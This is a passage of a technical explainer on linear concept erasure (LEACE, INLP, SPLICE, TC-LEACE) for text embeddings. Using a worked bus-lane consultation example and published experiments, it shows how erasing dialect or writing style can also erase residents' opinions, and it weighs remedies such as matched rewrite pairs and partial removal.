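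Three native speakers of African American English also judged 2,000 of the examples. The paper reports that all three agreed on whether the meaning was the same for 91.3% of them. The speakers probably accepted most of the rewrites, because one answer dominated several of the questions, but the agreement figure doesn't give the share of rewrites that changed the meaning, which is the error rate a team would need.

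The paper also used a classifier to label each original tweet and its standard version as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 3,245 cases (18.6%), including 444 where it switched between positive and negative. Labels became more positive about twice as often as they became more negative. The rewrites may have softened the tweets, or the classifier may have misread dialect as negative, as Törnberg's chatbots misread it as anger. These labels can't separate the two explanations.

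Random mistakes in a small share of the training data may not matter much. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* tested this by swapping the matching and opposite opinions in some of the training triplets. Accuracy on new triplets fell from 80.0% to 77.1% with 10% swapped, and to 64.1% with 30% swapped. With half swapped, training had almost no effect.

Consistent mistakes, such as always dropping habitual "be" or a hedge, do more harm than random ones because they don't cancel out. Fine-tuning treats the lost meaning as style, as does a style direction estimated from matched pairs, and adding pairs from the same language model would reinforce the error. Human rewrites such as those in ParallelAAVE avoid a language model's consistent mistakes, but rule-based rewrites such as Multi-VALUE's repeat any mistake in a rule wherever that rule applies. A team that uses machine rewrites should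 therefore have speakers of the dialect check a sample for recurring changes in meaning, and correct the prompt before generating the full training set.

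## What is lost when style and opinion go together

In the original bus lane example, style and stance were unrelated. Suppose instead that office workers write more formally than shopkeepers and are also more supportive of the lane. Style and stance are then correlated, so a method that removes everything that predicts style will also remove some of the information about stance.

### The bus lane example with a correlation

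Let s be 1 for comments that support the lane and −1 for comments that oppose it, and let c be 1 for formal comments and −1 for informal ones. Each comment has the embedding (s, 2c), as before. Half the comments support the lane and half are formal, so the correlation ρ between s and c is the average of s × c. At ρ = 0.6, 80% of formal comments support the lane and 80% of informal comments oppose it. At ρ = 0.9, both figures are 95%.

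Formal comments now have an average embedding of (ρ, 2) and informal ones (−ρ, −2), so the difference between the averages is d = (2ρ, 4). LEACE, the linear eraser that changes embeddings least, first judges how formal each comment is. The second coordinate records this exactly, so LEACE ignores the first and subtracts c/2 times d:

(s, 2c) − c(ρ, 2) = (s − ρc, 0)

Every comment is left with a single number, s − ρc:

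| Group | Share at ρ = 0.6 | Position | Share at ρ = 0.9 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal supporters | 10% | 1.6 | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| Formal supporters | 40% | 0.4 | 47.5% | 0.1 |
| Informal opponents | 40% | −0.4 | 47.5% | −0.1 |
| Formal opponents | 10% | −1.6 | 2.5% | −1.9 |

Before erasure, k-means with two clusters groups the comments by style. At ρ = 0.6, these clusters match stance for 80% of residents. After erasure, k-means splits the comments at zero, and the clusters match stance for all residents.

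At ρ = 0.9, grouping by style already matches stance for 95% of residents, and erasing style makes the clusters match stance much less well. Splitting at zero would lower the average squared error by only 0.036, because most supporters and most opponents are now 0.2 apart. Isolating one of the 2.5% groups lowers it by 0.093, so k-means does that and merges everyone else. The best possible match between these clusters and stance is 52.5%, barely better than putting everyone in one cluster. K-means starts isolating a small group once ρ exceeds √3 − 1, or about 0.73. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the same mechanism would apply with different ones.

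All the information about stance is still there after LEACE here, since positive numbers still mean support and negative ones opposition. A classifier could use that rule, but k-means groups points only by distance.

Other linear methods give very different results on the same comments. A least-squares classifier for style puts all its weight on the second coordinate, so projecting out its direction once leaves (s, 0), and the k-means clusters match stance perfectly at either correlation. INLP keeps training classifiers and removing their directions until style is unpredictable. Since stance alone predicts style correctly 80% or 95% of the time, the next round would remove s as well, leaving every comment at the same point.

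### Why complete erasure is the wrong target

No linear method can avoid this conflict. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for supporters and −1 for opponents, whatever their register. Formal writers then average ρ and informal writers −ρ, because formal writers support the lane more often. But linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts register better than a constant guess, requires the two averages to be equal. So if ρ isn't zero, a guarded embedding can't contain a linear measure of stance that treats both registers alike. He et al. prove this in general, and also show that the conflict remains even under full statistical independence from the unwanted attribute.

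They also estimate how much the conflict costs when scores are noisy. Let Δ be the gap in average score between supporters and opponents of the same register, measured in standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups, and erasure only shifts the two registers relative to each other, a formal supporter scores higher than an informal opponent with probability

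Φ((1 − ρ)Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Δ = 2, this is 92% with no correlation, 71% at ρ = 0.6 and 56% at ρ = 0.9. These are also the most common comparisons. At ρ = 0.9, about 90% of all pairs of a supporter and an opponent consist of a formal supporter and an informal opponent.

Removing style from nonlinear classifiers too has a cost that information theory can measure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if the new embedding Z reveals nothing about an attribute A, the information it keeps about the original embedding X is at most

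I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the embedding once the attribute is known. The proof assumes that the set of possible embeddings is finite and that no embedding occurs in more than one attribute group.

In the bus lane example, perfect erasure of style can preserve at most as much information about stance as the uncertainty about stance that remains once style is known. With no correlation between style and stance, that is 1 bit, which is all the information about stance. The limit falls to 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.6 and 0.29 bits at ρ = 0.9, so perfect erasure at ρ = 0.9 must destroy at least 71% of the information about who supports the lane.

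The paper also considers relaxed erasure, which allows some of the attribute to remain. An embedding that keeps u bits about the original must reveal at least u − H(X | A) bits about the attribute. At ρ = 0.9, preserving all the information about stance therefore reveals at least 0.71 bits about style, which is exactly as much as a resident's stance reveals about their register. Simai and colleagues likewise note that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible when the attribute is entangled with what the embedding should keep.

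A council needs people who agree to end up in the same cluster, even if someone can guess their register from the clusters. Completely erasing register from the embeddings can separate people who agree.

### Dialect and sentiment in tweets

In the paper that introduced INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues followed Elazar and Goldberg in predicting sentiment from tweets in two dialects. They varied how often each sentiment occurred with each dialect, while keeping both sentiments and both dialects equally common overall. In the 80/20 condition, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African American English, a correlation of ρ = 0.6.

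They trained a small network to predict sentiment, applied INLP to its hidden layer and retrained the final linear layer. The gap in the table is the difference between the dialects in how often the classifier recognised a given sentiment.

| Dialect split within the happy tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
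| 60/40 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70/30 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80/20 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Erasure barely reduced accuracy when dialect and sentiment were unrelated. In the 80/20 condition, it cut the gap by two-thirds but lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points.

Some of that fall is harmless, because erasure is meant to stop the classifier from using dialect to predict sentiment. The classifier was presumably doing this before erasure, since its accuracy rose with the imbalance and the test tweets had the same imbalance. Accuracy in the balanced condition, 0.75, is a rough estimate of what a classifier can do without this shortcut. On that basis, about 9 of the 17 points come from losing the shortcut, and the other 8, from 0.75 to 0.67, from losing information about sentiment. The same comparison gives a loss of 1 point for the 60/40 split and 9 points for the 70/30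 split.

This estimate may overstate the loss INLP causes. A network trained on unbalanced tweets can rely on dialect and learn less about sentiment, so some of the missing information may never have been there. The loss also depends on the number of rounds. In an appendix on the 80/20 condition, Ravfogel and colleagues report that accuracy barely fell during the first 180 rounds, while the gap shrank greatly. Accuracy fell more in later rounds, and the researchers describe their choice of how many to run as somewhat arbitrary.

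### Classifiers that use opinion to predict style

In the bus lane example, a single projection along the classifier's direction preserved stance because the second coordinate recorded style perfectly. Real embeddings are noisier. Suppose random noise with a variance of 1 is added to that coordinate. The best linear classifier then benefits from using stance as extra evidence about style, and its weights become proportional to

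(ρ, 2(1 − ρ²))

This direction is about 25° from the style axis at ρ = 0.6 and about 67° from it at ρ = 0.9. At 67° it points mostly along stance, so projecting it out would mainly remove residents' opinions.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that a classifier can make this mistake even when style alone predicts the label perfectly. The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Imagine four comments with these coordinates:

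| Comment | Stance | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly formal supporter | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very formal opponent | −1 | 2 |
| Very informal supporter | 1 | −2 |
| Mildly informal opponent | −1 | −0.5 |

The sign of the style coordinate separates formal from informal comments without error, but the mild comments are only 0.5 from the boundary. A max-margin classifier instead gives stance a weight of 0.6 and style a weight of 0.8, because this doubles the distance to 1. Projecting out the classifier's direction leaves a mixture of stance and style, 0.8 × stance − 0.6 × style, which further rounds of INLP can't separate.

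To test this on real text, the researchers trained sentiment classifiers that didn't use dialect, then applied INLP to the classifiers' embeddings. A good removal method should not have changed the predictions. On the dialect tweets, accuracy eventually fell below 60% at every correlation above zero that they tested. They didn't retrain the sentiment classifiers after applying INLP, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

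Stopping early caused a different problem. In an artificial dataset where text length was the unwanted feature, the researchers stopped removing it when the main classifier's accuracy first dropped. When the main-task and length labels agreed for 80% of texts, changing a text's length after this partial removal changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length.

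### Preserving a chosen label

If erasure threatens stance, an analyst can try to protect stance explicitly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it finds the linear transformation P that changes the embeddings least while removing their covariance with the unwanted label z. It adds a second condition, that their covariance with a chosen label y must stay the same:

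P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

If stance is the label to preserve, the method keeps the average difference between supporters' and opponents' embeddings unchanged. It can't work if the embeddings' covariances with style and with stance point in the same direction, because it would have to both remove and preserve that direction.

SPLICE and LEACE have the same kernel, meaning that they send the same directions to zero. Holstege and colleagues prove that when two projections have the same kernel, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions from either one's output. This is because an invertible linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other, so the new classifier can adjust its weights to compensate. By this measure, SPLICE preserves no more linear information about stance than LEACE.

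K-means has no weights to adjust, so stretching one coordinate can change its clusters. Add a third coordinate to the bus lane example, equal to 1 for long comments and −1 for short ones and unrelated to the others. At ρ = 0.6, splitting the comments in two lowers the average squared error by these amounts:

| Embeddings | Split by length | Split by stance | Resulting clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
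| After LEACE | 1 | 0.41 | Long and short comments |
| After SPLICE | 1 | 2.44 | Supporters and opponents |

A retrained linear classifier would make the same predictions from either set, but only SPLICE produces clusters that follow opinion.

SPLICE does this by exaggerating differences. In the two-coordinate example, it divides s − ρc by 1 − ρ² and places the result along the line (1, 2ρ). At ρ = 0.9, all distances are about 11 times as large as with LEACE, but the groups keep their relative positions. K-means therefore still isolates one of the small groups and merges everyone else. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that prioritizing covariance can distort the embeddings.

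Experiments with SPLICE show that it can preserve wanted information but can also exaggerate it. In one test, researchers erased language from E5 embeddings of online comments in English, German and French while preserving whether the comments were toxic. With classifiers that penalized large weights, SPLICE outperformed LEACE by more as the correlation between language and toxicity grew. In another test, they tried to stop language models from choosing "he" or "she" by occupational stereotype while preserving factual gender, as in "waitress". A one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7 in the original Llama 2 7B, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE made the model rely on factual gender more than it originally had.

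*MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) suggests limiting the distortion from style removal by changing embeddings only in ways that texts naturally vary. This might keep embeddings from moving to extreme positions, but comments also naturally vary by stance, so it wouldn't specifically protect opinions.

### Checking for style within each side

In the bus lane example, a linear probe fitted after LEACE predicts register no better than a constant guess across the whole collection. But among supporters alone, informal writers are at 1 + ρ and formal writers at 1 − ρ, so a single cutoff identifies each supporter's register.

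In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) looked for this pattern in BERT embeddings by training separate probes within each class of the main task. In one dataset, of dialect tweets, the task was to detect whether a tweet had mentioned another user. In another, of short biographies, the task was to tell surgeons from nurses, and the unwanted attribute was gender. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers for each dialect or gender, so guessing scores 50%.

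| Probe for the unwanted attribute | Dialect tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Within each task class, before LEACE | 81% | 99% |
| Within each task class, after LEACE | 69% | 98% |
| Across all texts, after LEACE | Under 55% | Under 55% |

Profession and gender coincided in 88% of the biographies. LEACE lowered the accuracy of classifying profession from 97% to 77%, but left gender almost perfectly detectable among people in the same profession. Similarly, in the bus lane example at high correlation, erasure pushes the two sides together but leaves each side divided by register.

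Erasure did less damage on the dialect tweets, where accuracy on the main task stayed at about 65%. The lowest accuracy for any combination of dialect and label rose from 39% to 50%, because the training tweets had a 90/10 imbalance that the test tweets lacked, so relying on dialect had been harmful. LEACE and SPLICE scored identically on this measure, as expected from the theorem about retrained classifiers, although these classifiers had a penalty on large weights.

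For a consultation, the within-class check means training one style probe on supporters and another on opponents.

### Remedy: fit the direction on matched pairs

Both versions in a matched pair express the same stance, so in the bus lane example each formal version differs from its informal version by (0, 4), whatever the value of ρ. Projecting out that direction leaves (s, 0), and k-means separates supporters from opponents even at ρ = 0.9. Noise in the style coordinate averages out over many pairs and does not tilt the direction towards stance.

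*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* also recommends pairs of this kind. The researchers argue that, with good pairs, training a model to represent both texts alike won't remove features the task needs. They warn that the result depends on the pairs being varied enough to cover every aspect of the unwanted attribute.

A team that used an overall style probe to judge the result would wrongly reject it. At ρ = 0.9, the remaining coordinate is pure stance, which predicts register with an AUC of 0.95. He and colleagues calculate what someone could achieve from the main label alone as

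AUC = 1/2 + |ρ|/2

for two equally common styles and sides. A higher score means that the embeddings reveal style beyond what stance does. A lower score doesn't rule this out, so the team still needs the check within each side.

### Remedy: fit within each stance

If a team has both style and stance labels, it can compare formal with informal supporters, and formal with informal opponents. In the bus lane example, both comparisons give the correct style direction, (0, 4). He et al. use this idea in TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that removes the covariance with the unwanted attribute separately within each class. In the example, TC-LEACE leaves (s, 2ρs), so everyone on the same side ends up at the same point.

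The researchers tested TC-LEACE on images, not text. In the first test, on chest X-ray embeddings, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the unwanted attribute was a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. In the second test, on photographs of faces, it helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly correlated.

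Too few residents in a consultation go against the trend. At ρ = 0.9, a random sample of 200 comments would contain about five informal supporters and five formal opponents, not enough for reliable averages in hundreds of dimensions. He and colleagues required at least 50 examples of every combination, which would take about 2,000 labelled comments here. Matched pairs avoid the problem because rewriting a comment can produce a combination that few residents provide.

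Stance labels also protect only stance. If supporters who write formally mostly want faster journeys and those who write informally mostly want cheaper ones, the method will treat this difference in their reasons as style.

Fitting each classifier within a single class doesn't make it safe to remove many directions. In their tweet experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier on tweets of a single sentiment, so that sentiment couldn't help it predict dialect. Sentiment accuracy still fell to 0.67 in the 80/20 condition.

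### Remedy: remove only part of the direction

The analyst can subtract a fraction α of what LEACE would remove. The bus lane embeddings then become

(s − αρc, 2(1 − α)c)

At ρ = 0.9, k-means separates supporters from opponents perfectly for any α between about 0.6 and 0.9. If α is much lower, k-means still groups texts mainly by style. Raising it much higher brings the two large groups so close together that k-means isolates a small one instead. The same range works at ρ = 0.6, so partial removal can compensate for a direction that contains some stance.

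If the direction comes from accurate matched pairs, the first coordinate (stance) stays at s and only the second (style) shrinks. Once α exceeds one half, stance varies more than style, so K-means clusters by stance however strongly the two are correlated. Removing more of the direction does no harm in this case, so partial removal is mainly useful when the team doubts that its direction is accurate.

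Pont and Garth's results on biographies give some support for partial removal. Without any erasure, accuracy for the worst-served group was 79%. It rose to 85% when they allowed INLP to leave about half of the measurable gender information, but fell to 59% when they required it to remove nearly all linear information about gender.

The experiment with text length shows that partial removal can also backfire. Each INLP projection may remove a direction that mixes style with opinion, so stopping after a few rounds can leave a mixture of the two where opinion used to be. Shrinking a single, carefully estimated direction is less risky. To choose how much to shrink it, the team can test several fractions on held-out matched pairs and keep the smallest that puts both comments in most pairs in the same cluster without merging comments that make different claims.

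### When a dialect group has its own view

Correlation is strongest when a community has a demand that few other people share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents write in a dialect, and 90 of them want to keep a bus stop outside a clinic. Only 10 of the other 900 respondents mention it. Let one coordinate be 1 for comments that ask to keep the stop and 0 for the rest, and suppose another coordinate records dialect exactly. LEACE changes the first coordinate as follows:

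| Respondents | Number | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers who want the stop | 90 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Other dialect speakers | 10 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Other respondents who want the stop | 10 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Everyone else | 890 | 0 | 0.09 |

The 90 dialect speakers are now close to the 890 people who never mentioned the stop and far from the 10 who agree with them. LEACE has made the two language groups' averages equal, as intended, but this has nearly hidden the community's main demand from any clustering algorithm.

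Removing a direction found from accurate matched pairs would leave the first column of positions unchanged, because rewriting a comment in standard English doesn't change what it asks for. The 100 people who want the stop could then form one cluster, 90% of them dialect speakers. A team that expects every cluster to have the same mix of dialects would mistake this correct result for a failure and might remove more of the embedding until the cluster disappeared.

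Rewriting comments can help show whether a cluster in one dialect also shares a demand or has only the dialect in common. The team rewrites a sample of the cluster's comments in standard English, has a speaker of the dialect check the meaning, and assigns each rewrite to its nearest cluster. If the comments share a demand, most rewrites should stay in the same cluster. The team can also have a speaker rewrite comments about other subjects in the dialect. If many of those move into the cluster, the clustering still groups people by how they write.
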